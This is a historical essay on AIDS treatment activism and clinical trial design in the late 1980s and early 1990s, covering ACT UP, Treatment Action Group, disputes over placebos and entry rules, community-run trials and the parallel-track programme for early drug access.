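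At the same conference, Barr ran after Margaret Fischl, a leading AZT researcher from Miami, to ask her to sign a petition calling on Hoffmann-La Roche to give its drug ddC to patients outside the trials. She looked terrified until he explained, then signed gladly because many of her own patients needed the drug. Barr remembered the petition as the first time activists and researchers had joined forces. In a speech to the conference, Staley admitted that activists had sometimes judged the scientists unfairly, and received a loud ovation, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

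A few days later the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, gave the closing address, and demonstrators drowned out every word with whistles and foghorns, as Barr had suggested. In 1990 the same activist often negotiated and shouted in the same week.

### What a seat was worth

Harrington wrote in *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research* (1993) that activists were "not given a warm welcome" when they first went to an ACTG meeting in November 1989. By 1993, they had voting representation on every ACTG committee, and outsiders could observe many of its sessions. Activists also sat on hospital ethics boards, drug companies' advisory boards, and a national panel that the Clinton administration had created to oversee AIDS research. The Community Constituency Group had grown to 30 members, and from 1996 every ACTG site had to have its own community advisory board.

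A vote could achieve more on some committees than on others. In *Once We Were Warriors*, Harrington looked back on his four years in the Community Constituency Group. He first sat on the committee for opportunistic infections, where the researchers were mostly younger and willing to listen. The ACTG ran several studies of these infections that it had neglected in the 1980s, when it was concentrating on AZT.

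In 1992 Harrington moved to the most powerful committee in the network, which tested drugs against HIV itself. He got much less done there. Some of its researchers still resented ACT UP's attacks on them in 1990, and the drugs were worse. Larry Corey, who chaired the ACTG, had already told him after an argument over one failed drug, "We're scientists, not alchemists," and Harrington conceded that Corey was right.

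That committee also approved a trial of Roche's drug saquinavir, although the company had never found the highest dose that people could tolerate. According to Harrington, in *Before the Discovery of HAART*, Roche refused to give the committee its early data and instead showed it to the two lead investigators in the hallway. They came back and told everyone else that the dosing looked fine. The dose later turned out to be far too low. Harrington's seat on the committee gave him a vote but not access to the data, which most of the scientists on the committee had not seen either.

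Activists also won places on the FDA's advisory committees, which recommend whether the agency should approve a drug. Harrington was the temporary community representative on the committee that considered ddC in April 1992. The data were hard to interpret, and the drug could cause crippling nerve pain. The activists at the hearing strongly favoured approval. Harrington did not think the drug looked effective, but he voted for approval because patients so badly needed new treatments. The committee narrowly recommended limited approval. Harrington later judged that ddC, as doctors used it then, had not helped patients.

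Whether he represented patients well depends on whether his job was to convey their wishes or to use what he had learned on their behalf. He did convey their wishes, provided that the activists at the hearing wanted what other patients wanted. But if he was there to use what he had learned, he should have trusted his own reading of the data. Researchers had let activists in partly because they could say what patients would accept and partly because the best of them understood the science, and on ddC, patients' wishes and the science supported different votes.

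### Who was missing

Gay researchers had some reason to resent the activists' claim to speak for patients. Donald Abrams, a prominent gay AIDS researcher, asked what right they had to think they represented the gay community when he was there too, "just on the other side of the fence". Epstein noted that activists were often more radical than most of the gay men they spoke for. A gay doctor who treated AIDS patients every day might well have known as much about their wishes as an activist did, though his career also depended on the trials.

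"I never represented people with AIDS," Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, told Epstein. "I represented activists." She meant that activists were only some of the people with AIDS. Nobody with the disease had elected her, and most patients had never been to an ACT UP meeting. They may still have been better off with her taking part than with nobody, but they would not necessarily have asked for the same things.

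The NIH required the Community Constituency Group to include every community that HIV affected, and its members became more varied over time, but gay men remained dominant. The government also sometimes defined a patients' representative loosely. In 1990, when NIAID listed the ways it involved patients, its example for the committee that chose drugs for testing was Ramon Torres, a hospital doctor who advised Gay Men's Health Crisis. ACT UP had demanded full voting seats on that committee, among others, for people with AIDS, people with HIV and their advocates.

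People inside ACT UP made a similar complaint about the organisation itself. *ACT UP, Racism, and the Question of How To Use History* (2012), by the sociologist Deborah Gould, draws on her own years in the group and on interviews with other members. Members of colour in New York formed a caucus, the Majority Action Committee, partly because they kept having to argue against racist assumptions in the group, such as the idea that people of colour were more likely to use drugs. In 1990 the caucus complained that ACT UP had protested against the appointment of a black health commissioner in New York without consulting AIDS activists in black and Latino communities, although the caucus thought the protest itself was justified.

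Gould reported that some members responded to talk of women, prisoners or people of colour by asking, "what does this have to do with AIDS?" Kendall Thomas, a member in New York, recalled that those discussions were always about something specific to AIDS. For example, women with HIV were dying of infections that the official definition of AIDS left out, and researchers kept women out of drug trials.

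Barr, who is white and HIV-positive, thought that many white middle-class men had come to ACT UP enraged by a system that had always looked after them before. He thought that when others widened the agenda, these men felt the new issues had nothing to do with them. Gould added that most of them had housing and could see a doctor, but lacked a drug that worked. A woman without health insurance needed several other things besides a new drug, and the drug was perhaps not her first need.

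ACT UP fought for women's admission to trials, medical treatment for prisoners and national health insurance, so these criticisms do not show that the leading activists neglected everyone else. Keith Cylar, a black member in New York, said in a 1990 interview that ACT UP was as racist as any other organisation, but he also praised it for being the first to point out that people of colour were not getting into AIDS drug trials. Gould used his remarks to argue against dismissing the whole group as racist. His remarks also suggest that claiming to represent all patients had some effect on the activists who made the claim, because other members could hold them to it.

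### Co-optation and the split

Co-optation happens when an institution takes in its critics and they stop pressing it as hard. Some ACT UP members opposed meeting with government officials at all, while others did so every few weeks. In 1991 some members in New York proposed a six-month moratorium on these meetings.

A six-month pause in meetings was a reasonable proposal, because meetings let officials look responsive while changing little, and talk mainly to the activists they find easiest to deal with. But for some of the members who were meeting officials, six months was a large part of the time they could expect to live, and they must have found it hard to treat the proposal to wait as a question of tactics.

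ACTG 076, a trial that began enrolling in 1991, was another source of conflict. It tested whether giving AZT to pregnant women with HIV would protect their babies from infection. Some women in ACT UP objected that the ACTG had done little research on women's own health and was now studying them as a danger to their children. They worried about what AZT would do to the mothers, whose virus might become resistant to it. About three-quarters of the babies would have escaped infection without AZT, so the trial would expose many of them to a toxic drug they didn't need. Other activists wanted the trial to go ahead because there was no other known way to prevent these infections.

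In February 1994, the researchers ended the trial early so that every woman in it could have AZT. About 8 percent of the babies in the AZT group had HIV, compared with about 25 percent in the placebo group. On whether AZT could protect babies, the trial's opponents were wrong to want it stopped, and stopping it would have led to children's deaths. They had a better case about what the trial did not test, because a trial can find a way to protect babies and still leave their mothers without good evidence about their own treatment. Few people on either side could have joined the trial themselves, so all of them should have been more cautious about speaking for the women who could.

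Members of ACT UP/New York's Treatment and Data Committee left to form Treatment Action Group (TAG) on 22 January 1992, according to TAG's *TAG at Ten*. TAG's *Annals of Crisis* explains that about a dozen of them wanted to concentrate on research, that infighting was getting in the way, and that many of ACT UP's leaders and members were falling ill or dying. By this account, the split was mainly a division of labour.

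Gould put more weight on how access to top scientists and officials had affected the group. Some activists, mainly men on the Treatment and Data Committee, got to know them around 1989 and 1990. A better drug now seemed within reach to these activists, and some concluded that ACT UP should work on nothing else. Members who cared about access to health care feared that the movement was about to leave poorer patients behind. The men with HIV feared that ACT UP would abandon them, as the rest of society had. Gould thought these fears went unaddressed because everyone treated the quarrel as a political disagreement.

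Sarah Schulman, a former member of ACT UP/New York, puts far more emphasis on women and people of colour in her history of the group, *Let the Record Show* (2021), than most earlier accounts do. She rejects the idea that a handful of men did the work that mattered.

The activists also disagreed about when the trouble began. Barr told NPR that the turning point was a protest at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York in December 1989. Members had planned a silent protest against the archbishop's opposition to condoms, but Michael Petrelis stood on a pew and screamed at him during Mass. Barr thought that from then on, members put venting anger before strategy. Petrelis conceded that his outburst served no tactical purpose, but he still thought it was necessary and denied that ACT UP became less effective.

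The charge of co-optation does not fit TAG well. Five days after the split, eight of its members chained themselves to trucks outside a drug company in Massachusetts to protest the price of one of its drugs. In early 1993 police arrested TAG members at Hoffmann-La Roche, and eight days later Harrington and his colleague Gregg Gonsalves were in Senator Edward Kennedy's office, watching the Senate debate reforms that TAG had proposed. At the end of that year, Harrington released a scathing report on the ACTG's trials at one of its own meetings. Epstein found little or no evidence that the insiders had been co-opted in any fundamental sense, although he thought working with researchers had brought their views on science closer together.

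Critics had better grounds for complaint about whom TAG answered to. ACT UP made decisions at large open meetings, where a member who had done the reading still had to persuade people who had not. TAG was a small group that met in its members' apartments. It could work faster, but nobody outside it could vote its proposals down. In 1994 it took a plan for testing saquinavir to the FDA before consulting other activists, and Harrington later admitted this was a mistake. Kurth (1998) still called TAG "self-appointed" in *Marked Man*, a friendly profile of Harrington.

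The insiders still depended on people angrier than themselves. At the AIDS conference in Florence in 1991, Barr and others from Gay Men's Health Crisis told the Harvard organisers of the next conference, planned for Boston, that activists would boycott it unless the United States lifted its ban on HIV-positive visitors. Barr's colleagues presented themselves as moderates. Barr promised peaceful demonstrations but said he could not answer for other, more frustrated activists. The organisers moved the conference to Amsterdam. In the week of the boycott threat, Barr and Harrington had a long and rather drunken dinner with Larry Corey and Daniel Hoth, the official whose office protesters had occupied the year before.

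## Clean data and practical trials: the dispute over trial design

Treatment activists used much of their new access to researchers to argue about the rules of clinical trials. They asked why a trial had to turn away people who had already taken another drug, or forbid participants to take a medicine that prevented pneumonia. Researchers usually answered that these rules kept the data clean, meaning that only the drug could explain a difference between the groups. Some activists came to loathe the phrase. Epstein records that in 1989 one of them told a Senate subcommittee that people with AIDS felt no awe for that "strange and abstract god, clean data".

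Doctors had argued over this for years. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale's medical school, described two views of what a trial is for. In the view he called fastidious, a trial should isolate a drug's effect, so researchers choose similar patients and hold them to strict rules. In the pragmatic view, a trial should help doctors decide what to prescribe, so researchers admit varied patients and let them receive ordinary care. A fastidious trial of AZT might take only people within a narrow range of CD4 counts who were on no other drugs, while a pragmatic one might take anyone whose doctor was considering AZT and leave the rest of the treatment to the doctor.

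Robert Levine, a professor of medicine and ethicist at Yale, described Feinstein's distinction in a 1986 book. John James then wrote about it in a September 1988 *AIDS Treatment News* article defending trials run by community doctors, and other activists adopted it from his article. Epstein lists taking sides in an existing dispute among experts as one of the four tactics by which activists gained credibility. A researcher could hardly dismiss an objection as ignorant when a Yale professor had published it in a leading medical journal.

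Feinstein's distinction concerns which patients a trial admits and how doctors treat them. It does not settle whether to randomise or use a placebo, since a pragmatic trial can do both. Activists sometimes confused these questions, and their objections to some rules were stronger than their objections to others.

### Placebos

After the FDA approved AZT for seriously ill people, the ACTG began two trials in healthier people. Protocol 016 tested the drug in people with mild symptoms and Protocol 019 in people with none. Nobody had shown that any treatment helped these patients, so the researchers compared AZT with a placebo. Because few of the patients would fall ill in any one year, the trials had to be large and long. According to Epstein, Protocol 019 had 428 people on placebo, about three times as many as the 1986 trial, and its researchers expected it to run for several years. The gay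 press wrote of "death by placebo".

Thomas Chalmers of the Harvard School of Public Health thought the objection to placebos was understandable when patients were about to die, but much weaker for people without symptoms, because they might never develop AIDS and an ineffective drug could make them ill. Earlier drugs had also given researchers reason for caution. According to the National Academies, French researchers announced in 1985 that a drug called HPA-23 had cured several patients, but further experience did not bear this out. In a small trial, suramin, an old treatment for sleeping sickness that acted strongly against HIV, caused severe side effects in many patients and at least two deaths. The Catholic Health Association's *AIDS and Changes in Clinical Research Methods* describes a conference where several speakers argued that scientifically unsound research cannot be ethical, because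 it exposes people to risk without teaching anyone anything.

ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* called placebo trials "a medically-sanctioned form of Russian roulette", but it also raised a practical objection. It argued that these trials did not produce "quick, clean data" because participants took other drugs or dropped out, and researchers then had to enrol more people to compensate. One man who found out that he was on placebo in 019 told a reporter that he had not agreed to donate his body to science. He had secretly started taking dextran sulfate, an unapproved drug available through the buyers clubs.

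ACT UP's alternative of comparing a new drug with the standard treatment was sound, and researchers often did this. Where no standard treatment existed, ACT UP proposed comparing two new drugs, but this design had a serious flaw. If two untested drugs do equally well, the trial cannot show whether both work or neither does. If one does better, that may be only because the other is toxic.

Chalmers's caution about AZT turned out to be justified. Researchers ended the placebo comparison in trial 019 early because AZT had delayed the onset of AIDS, but the benefit was temporary. In the long run, the people on placebo seem to have missed little, though they could not have known this in 1988.

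### Other medicines

In trials 016 and 019, researchers also told participants not to take drugs to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which killed many people with AIDS. These drugs included pentamidine, which patients could inhale as a mist. A community doctor recalled a patient who handed him a laboratory slip and started crying because the trial's rules barred him from taking pentamidine. The doctor first told the patient that he did not believe him, because "nobody would do that".

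Banning other medicines makes a trial's results easier to interpret. According to the National Academies, people with advanced AIDS often took ten or more drugs, so when a trial patient developed a rash or anaemia, it was hard to tell which drug had caused it. Preventing pneumonia would also delay the illnesses that researchers needed to count, so the trial would take longer.

But the ban seems the hardest of the strict rules to defend. Researchers could have made a fair comparison without it. If participants are assigned to AZT at random, about as many people in each group will take pentamidine, and a difference between the groups is still most likely due to AZT. The ban's main benefit was speed, but it left participants open to a preventable and often fatal pneumonia. It also made the results less useful, because doctors in private practice had begun giving preventive drugs routinely and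 needed to know what AZT did for patients who were taking them.

Researchers at first banned alternative therapies too, such as herbal remedies. Many participants took them anyway without reporting it, and others refused to join or stay. The researchers gradually gave in, partly because unreported remedies harm the analysis more than reported ones.

### Who could join

Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, had cytomegalovirus retinitis, an infection that destroys the eye. He wanted to join a trial of a drug he thought might save his sight, but the researchers would not take him because he had already used another drug for the infection. "You only get to be a pure subject once," he told a gay newspaper in 1989, shortly before he died. His roommate had decided to put off treatment to stay eligible for a good trial.

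Researchers had a reason for excluding people like Sutton. A patient who has not responded to one drug may have an infection that is harder to treat, and if chance put more of these patients in one group than the other, the comparison would be unfair. But trials can avoid this imbalance in other ways, such as by randomising previously treated patients separately. The exclusion also gave people like Sutton's roommate a reason to go without treatment, which the trial's designers probably did not intend.

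People who could not tolerate AZT had a similar complaint. ACT UP estimated that they made up half of everyone with AIDS. Most trials of drugs against HIV either tested AZT or compared it with something newer, and researchers could not randomly assign these patients to a drug they were unable to take. ACT UP asked for an extra group in each trial, outside the randomisation, in which these patients would all get the new drug. Researchers would learn something about side effects from such a group, but without a fair comparison they could not tell whether the drug worked.

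Many trials also accepted only patients whose laboratory results fell within narrow limits. Some required a positive test for p24, a protein from the virus, although not everyone with AIDS tests positive for it. Researchers preferred similar patients because they could then detect a drug's effect with fewer people, and they thought it wrong to expose more people than necessary to an experimental drug. That principle makes most sense when taking part in a trial is a burden, but for people with no other treatment, a smaller trial mainly meant that more of them were turned away.

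At the end of 1991, women made up less than 7 percent of participants in ACTG trials, according to the National Academies. After thalidomide, researchers feared harming a fetus, and every trial required a negative pregnancy test and birth control. Women also heard less about trials and faced more obstacles to joining them. Few people who injected drugs took part either. The early participants were nearly all white, middle-class gay men. They tended to be well informed and able to finish a trial, so researchers found it convenient to keep recruiting them.

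Activists had a moral argument and a scientific one against these exclusions. If a trial was the only way to get a promising drug, it was unfair to offer places mostly to middle-class white men. And if doctors were going to prescribe the drug to women and drug users, researchers ought to find out whether it was safe and effective for them. This is the clearest example of a tactic Epstein describes, joining moral claims to claims about method. Even a researcher unmoved by fairness had to explain how a result from one kind of patient would apply to the rest.

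The two arguments support the same change only up to a point. A trial with 392 patients, 7 percent of them women, would have about 27 women, or 14 in each group. If 20 percent of patients die without the drug and 10 percent die with it, three women might die without the drug and one with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Admitting these women is fairer than turning them away, but researchers would learn almost nothing about how the drug works in women unless they enrolled several hundred.

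Opening trials to more people did not by itself bring them in, either. Advocates asked for child care, translators and travel vouchers, and by the early 1990s the National Academies saw little sign that groups other than gay men were joining in appreciable numbers. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors had left syphilis untreated in some 400 black men. Many black Americans distrusted medical research because of that study and may not have seen a place in a trial as a benefit.

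### How evasion spoils a trial

Activists claimed that strict rules produced worse data when patients evaded them. A simple calculation shows how this can happen.

Suppose again that 20 percent of patients die without a new drug and 10 percent die with it. Researchers commonly want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5 percent chance of announcing one when the drug does nothing. The number of patients they need in each group is then roughly

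n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, and 7.85 follows from the 80 and 5 percent. With rates of 0.20 and 0.10, n comes to about 196.

Now let 30 percent of the control group get hold of the drug elsewhere, and let 20 percent of the treated group stop taking it. The death rate in the control group falls to 17 percent (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10). In the treated group it rises to 12 percent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20). The drug works exactly as well as before, but the difference between the groups has shrunk from ten percentage points to five. Since the formula squares that difference, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients:

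| | Everyone follows the rules | Some patients evade them |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the control group | 20% | 17% |
| Deaths in the treated group | 10% | 12% |
| Patients needed in each group | about 196 | about 775 |

Researchers unaware of the evasion would still enrol 196 people in each group. They would have only about a 29 percent chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that halves deaths, and would probably report that the drug had failed.

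Researchers could not fix this by excluding patients who broke the rules. Patients hid what they were doing, and those who sought another drug may have been sicker or better informed than the rest. Removing them would leave two groups that were no longer alike, which randomisation is supposed to prevent.

The 30 and 20 percent are only illustrations, and it is hard to know how common evasion was. Martin Delaney of Project Inform told a meeting of infectious disease specialists in 1988 that patients were cheating and paying bribes to get into trials, and that some mixed their pills together so that everyone would get at least some of the drug. Delaney was an advocate with a case to make, but the National Academies also describe widespread hidden use of other treatments, and Epstein interviewed researchers as well as activists. Michelle Roland, the San Francisco activist, told him that AIDS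 research would be muddy whatever anyone did, and that the choice was whether to know where it was muddy.

Looser rules also have drawbacks. If a trial admits healthier patients, so that the drug cuts deaths from 10 percent to 5, the formula gives about 430 patients in each group instead of 196. That is still fewer than 775, although the strict trial would be the smaller of the two if there were less evasion. Not every rule change reduces cheating, either. Letting patients take pentamidine openly removes their reason to hide it, but broadening the entry criteria doesn't stop a patient who suspects he is on placebo from wanting the real drug.

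### What the statisticians accepted

Susan Ellenberg, the head of biostatistics for AIDS trials at NIAID, told activists in 1989 that she saw merit in some of their proposals. That November she organised a conference on trial design for the NIH and FDA. She then set up a working group in which statisticians, doctors, activists and people with AIDS discussed new designs. According to the National Academies, this group gave activists their first access to the regular work of the ACTG.

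In November 1990, several prominent statisticians, including Ellenberg, replied to ACT UP's agenda in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Design considerations for AIDS trials* (Byar, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 1990) defended randomisation as the best way to judge AIDS drugs accurately and suggested extending it to phase 1 trials. The statisticians thought researchers should randomise only patients for whom no treatment was obviously preferable. They also wanted trials to admit more kinds of patients, because doctors would later offer the drugs to all of them and the results would apply more widely. They agreed that someone who developed an opportunistic infection during a trial of an HIV drug should be free to join a trial for that infection as well. Activists had been asking why patients could not be in two trials at once, according to a review of Epstein's book in *Issues in Science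 and Technology*.

Byar and colleagues also discussed factorial designs, which test two drugs in the same trial. Researchers randomly assign each patient to the first drug, the second, both or neither, so every patient provides evidence on both drugs. These designs suited people who were going to take several medicines anyway.

Statisticians who met alongside the ACTG wrote another report, *Issues in the design of drug trials for AIDS*, by Lefkopoulou, Schoenfeld, Smith and others. Like Byar's group, they held that the principles of clinical trials applied to AIDS as much as to any other disease, since some promising drugs would turn out to be useless or harmful. Rebecca Smith, a co-author from ACT UP/New York, had argued in a 1989 letter to *Science* that trials could serve both patients' immediate needs and the long-term aims of research.

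Activists thus won broader entry criteria, more varied participants and permission to take other medicines, but trials still used randomisation and placebos. The result was close to Feinstein's pragmatic trial, except that it kept the control group. It was less new than it may have seemed to infectious disease researchers, because cancer researchers had already made many of the same changes. Ellenberg had worked in cancer research before AIDS, so her support for the activists' ideas is partly evidence that they had picked the right side of an old argument.

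### Trials run by patients' own doctors

Some patients and doctors had begun running their own trials instead of waiting for better government ones. In San Francisco, doctors with many AIDS patients formed the County Community Consortium in 1985, under Donald Abrams of San Francisco General Hospital. In New York, people with AIDS and sympathetic doctors, among them Joseph Sonnabend, opened the Community Research Initiative (CRI) in May 1987. Patients at the CRI helped decide which drugs to test and whether to use placebos. In both cities, people could join a trial at their usual doctor's office, and the doctor could often keep track of those who dropped out.

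These groups made their reputation with aerosolised pentamidine, which patients inhaled as a mist. Doctors already used pentamidine to treat *Pneumocystis* pneumonia and had good reason to hope that small regular doses would prevent it. Researchers in NIAID's network rated a trial a high priority in February 1987, but spent more than a year rewriting protocols and negotiating with the manufacturer, Lyphomed, before they enrolled anyone. In May 1987 Michael Callen, a board member of the CRI, and other activists asked Anthony Fauci to recommend the drug in federal guidelines. Fauci refused because no data showed that it worked. Callen told his board that they would have to test it themselves.

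Fauci was probably right to want data, but his own institute was failing to collect them. The San Francisco group ran a trial with money from Lyphomed and the University of California after NIAID turned it down. Every participant got one of three doses of pentamidine. A trial like this can show without a placebo that a drug works, if one dose prevents more pneumonia than another. If all three doses had done equally well, the researchers would have learned little.

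FDA officials visited the CRI's offices to check its methods and paperwork, and in 1989 the agency approved aerosolised pentamidine to prevent the pneumonia. Epstein writes that the FDA examined data from both cities and that it had never before approved a drug solely on community-based research. The National Academies attribute the approval to the San Francisco trial alone.

Pentamidine suited this kind of research unusually well. Doctors knew the drug, the pneumonia was common, and they could diagnose it without a research laboratory. Most doctors' offices could not run trials that depended on elaborate blood tests. Project Inform ran into a worse problem when it organised its own study of compound Q, an extract of a Chinese cucumber plant, without oversight from the FDA or an ethics board. It argued that patients were already taking the drug and would be safer if a doctor supervised them.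 Two participants fell into comas and died, and the FDA halted the study. The agency later let Delaney restart it with an ethics board in place.

The community trials soon had official backing. A presidential commission on AIDS heard from the CRI's leaders in February 1988 (*Research Hearing*, 1988), and its report that year urged direct federal funding for such groups. The American Foundation for AIDS Research, a private charity, became a chief funder, and in October 1989 NIAID started its own community trials network. The network had a model in cancer research, where the National Cancer Institute already paid community doctors to enrol their patients in trials. ACT UP estimated in 1989 that only about 7,000 people, fewer than one in 200 Americans with HIV, had ever joined an AIDS trial.

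### Why some activists wanted stricter trials

In 1988 members of ACT UP/New York wrote that giving a placebo to anyone who was seriously ill was unethical. By 1994 nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos when no treatment for a condition had proved effective, and many described their earlier position as naive. Epstein found that several leading activists, especially on the East Coast, had moved towards what Feinstein called the fastidious view and now wanted hard data more than flexible rules.

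Harrington set out his reasons in December 1993. He wrote that AIDS research suffered from inadequate drugs, markers and trials, and that trial designers could do most about the trials. He gave ganciclovir, a treatment for cytomegalovirus, as an example of a drug that works so well that nobody needs a randomised trial to see it. AZT and its relatives had much smaller effects. By the formula above, a trial of a drug that cuts deaths from 20 percent to 17 needs about 2,600 patients in each group, and an individual patient or doctor could not notice such an effect. Activists in 1988 had expected that good drugs were on the way and that strict trials were holding them up. When the drugs proved weak, activists could no longer tell from experience which ones were worth taking.

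Harrington's clearest example of bad evidence was an Army study of gp160, a protein from the surface of HIV. The Army's researchers injected it into 30 people with HIV in the hope of strengthening their immune response, but had no randomised control group. They afterwards divided the patients by whether they had responded, and reported that CD4 counts fell more slowly in the responders. But the responders had started with higher counts, so they may have responded and stayed well because their immune systems were healthier to begin with. Despite this weak evidence, the study raised hopes, and Congress set aside $20 million for a large trial. ACT UP members demonstrated at the manufacturer's gates.

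He was just as hard on the ACTG, complaining that when a trial's overall result was disappointing, researchers searched the data for a subgroup of patients who seemed to have benefited. Anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one like that by chance. The ACTG also lost track of most participants before its trials ended, and more than three-quarters of those in trial 019 had left by the time it closed in 1993. Steve Lagakos, a Harvard statistician who had helped write the reply to ACT UP in 1990, remarked that activists would be less angry about such analyses if the drugs were better. Harrington agreed and said this was why patients needed honest statistics.

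The activists' years of working with researchers probably also played a part, as Epstein thought, and other activists accused them of conservatism. But Harrington's reasons explain the timing better, because the large AZT trials had disappointed everyone by 1993. His reasons are also consistent with the fact that these activists kept much of their earlier programme. Harrington still wanted researchers to answer questions that mattered to patients and to stop collecting data that nobody needed. In 1992 Rebecca Smith had joined Abrams and several eminent statisticians in calling for "really large, simple, randomized trials" of HIV drugs.

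But large trials take time, and many people with AIDS still had no effective treatment. When Harrington and his colleagues asked that the first protease inhibitors go through large trials before approval, other activists accused them of keeping drugs from dying people.

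## Access before approval: the parallel track

The activists who accused Harrington of keeping drugs from dying people argued that a dying person has a right to risk taking an untested drug. His own committee in ACT UP had once pressed the same principle on the government.

By the late 1980s people with AIDS were demanding places in experiments, but American research ethics had developed to protect people from them. In 1966 the doctor Henry Beecher published a review of unethical experiments, and reports of the Tuskegee study followed. Congress then set up a national commission. In its Belmont report of 1978, the commission asked researchers to respect the people they studied, weigh risks against benefits and choose subjects fairly. According to the National Academies, the commission wanted researchers to distinguish sharply between an experiment and a treatment, because the hope of a cure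 could draw patients into dangerous research. Most writers on the subject saw taking part in research as a sacrifice for the public good, and thought that poor people and minorities had made more than their share of that sacrifice.

### The argument and its objections

Set out in steps, the activists' argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person with AIDS who has no effective treatment will probably die soon.
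2. For that person, even a small chance that a new drug works can justify a large risk.
3. Only the patient can say how much risk that chance is worth.
4. The patient bears the risk, so nobody else has a good reason to forbid it.
5. The government should therefore allow the drug as soon as researchers know a tolerable dose.

Some activists applied this to anyone who wanted the drug, including people who could have joined a trial. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991), which draws mainly on interviews with the people involved, calls this view essentially libertarian. Neil Schram, who chaired the AIDS task force of a gay and lesbian doctors' group, objected that many patients already had a proven treatment in AZT, and that only those who could not tolerate it or were getting sicker on it needed something new.

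The chance that an untested drug works is also easy to overestimate. By Levi's figures, about 29 percent of new drugs drop out in phase 1 and another 39 percent fail in phase 2, so more than half of the drugs that get through phase 1 fail in phase 2. Some of them do harm. William Schultz of the consumer group Public Citizen suggested judging any access scheme by whether it would let through laetrile, a quack cancer remedy. Laetrile could presumably pass a safety test, but there was no evidence that it worked.

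Schram also doubted that patients would know enough to choose well among untested drugs. This objection is only partly right. A patient can understand that nobody knows whether a drug works and still decide to take the risk. But a patient choosing among several such drugs has little evidence to guide the choice, and people with AIDS in 1989 were hearing about a lot of drugs. Consent can also be less free than it looks. The National Academies noted that for some people with HIV, a trial might be the only way to see a doctor who knew the disease.

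The weakest step in the argument is the claim that only the patient bears the risk. If people can get a drug without joining its trial, fewer of them may agree to be assigned at random to receive it or not. The trial then takes longer, and people who fall ill later have to wait longer for its results. Jerome Groopman, a Boston AIDS doctor, said that if anyone could decide at any point which drugs to take, "then you will not be able to do a clinical trial". Drug companies raised another danger to later patients. According to the National Academies, they warned that the expense of giving drugs away might persuade companies, especially small biotechnology firms, that AIDS drugs were a bad investment.

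The activists' formal proposal limited early access to people who could not join a trial, which largely avoided drawing volunteers away from trials. But it depended on doctors and patients respecting the limit, and on trials enrolling people as fast as the access programme did.

### Older routes to an untested drug

Doctors had been getting unapproved drugs for individual patients for decades, mostly by telephone. Until the early 1980s the FDA had no written policy on this. According to Nichols, its medical officers agreed to a request if the manufacturer would supply the drug, the doctor would prescribe it, the patient consented, and there was some reason to think the drug was neither a fraud nor a poison. People came to call this compassionate use. It was quick, but it favoured patients whose doctors knew which drugs were in testing, and it let some useless or toxic drugs reach people who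 were not desperately ill.

A 1987 FDA rule on the treatment IND (investigational new drug) allowed a company to give an experimental drug to people with a serious or life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative. The company needed evidence that the drug was relatively safe and "may be effective", and it had to be testing the drug and seeking approval. By March 1990 the FDA had approved 18 treatment INDs, and almost 20,000 patients had received drugs through them. Activists complained that the agency interpreted "may be effective" so strictly that most of these drugs reached patients only after the trials had ended, in the last months before approval. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral drugs division, thought the rules already allowed very early access.

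Patients also went around the FDA through buyers' clubs, which brought in unapproved drugs and approved ones that cost less abroad. In 1988 the government agreed to let individuals import small amounts of foreign drugs for their own use, so it officially tolerated some of this trade.

The underground trade in ddC, another HIV drug, shows what patients risked by getting drugs this way. Harrington (1996) recalled that activists began pressing Hoffmann-La Roche in 1990 to release ddC early. The company refused, and thousands of people took underground copies. Roche later sent samples to the FDA, which found that the pills contained anything from no ddC to ten times the recommended dose, enough to cause permanent nerve damage. Although Roche wanted to discredit the underground and may have chosen bad samples, the FDA measured the doses itself.

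Project Inform had a similar trade-off in mind when it ran its unofficial study of compound Q, in which two patients died. Until then, compound Q had been known for its laboratory results against HIV, and its main medical use had been to induce abortions in China. Patients and doctors learned from the deaths that the drug could be lethal. They probably learned this sooner because the patients were being monitored; if the same people had taken it at home, their doctors might well have blamed AIDS. The study therefore supports both Project Inform's claim that supervision was better than none and the critics' claim that an ethics board should have seen the plan first. The FDA seems to have partly accepted both claims. It often barred researchers from drug trials for life over lesser offences, but it let Delaney resume under an ethics board, though compound Q never became an AIDS treatment.

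### How the parallel track worked

Jim Eigo and other members of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee wanted a form of access broader than the treatment IND and safer than the underground. Activists presented the idea to NIAID officials and researchers in April 1988. Eigo defined the parallel track as a program that would open at the start of phase 2 for people who were ineligible for a drug's trials and had no reasonable alternative. *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* called it the first real chance to stop shutting out people who could not tolerate AZT.

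Anthony Fauci at first rejected the idea because he thought it would compete with the trials. Activists persuaded him that it need not compete if it took only people who could not enter the trials. He also worried about signs that patients were breaking trial rules, and thought they might comply better if a trial were not their only way to get a drug. Levi suggests that Fauci also hoped to soften the activists' harsh personal criticism of him.

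In August 1989 a wide range of AIDS groups signed a statement on who should qualify. It included people who lived too far from a trial, people who were too sick to join one, and people who needed another medicine that the trial prohibited. The government published its own proposal on 21 May 1990, the day ACT UP demonstrated at the NIH. As Nichols describes it, a patient had to meet three conditions:

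- The patient had a significant HIV-related illness or was in imminent danger of one.
- The patient could not join a trial, because of its entry rules, severe illness or undue hardship such as a long journey.
- Approved treatments had stopped working for the patient, or the patient could not take them.

The manufacturer supplied the drug and had to show that it could make enough for both the trials and the parallel track. It also needed promising evidence that the drug worked, a reasonable starting dose, and a plan for checking whether the parallel track was slowing the trials. Trial enrolment had to begin before the parallel track opened or at the same time.

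Data collection was much lighter than in a trial. Doctors reported on their patients, and a monitoring board would compare the reports with the trial results. A single national panel would do the work of the local ethics boards, because many community doctors had no access to one. Larry Corey of the ACTG complained that the draft assigned no one to evaluate the parallel track itself and provided no money for the evaluation.

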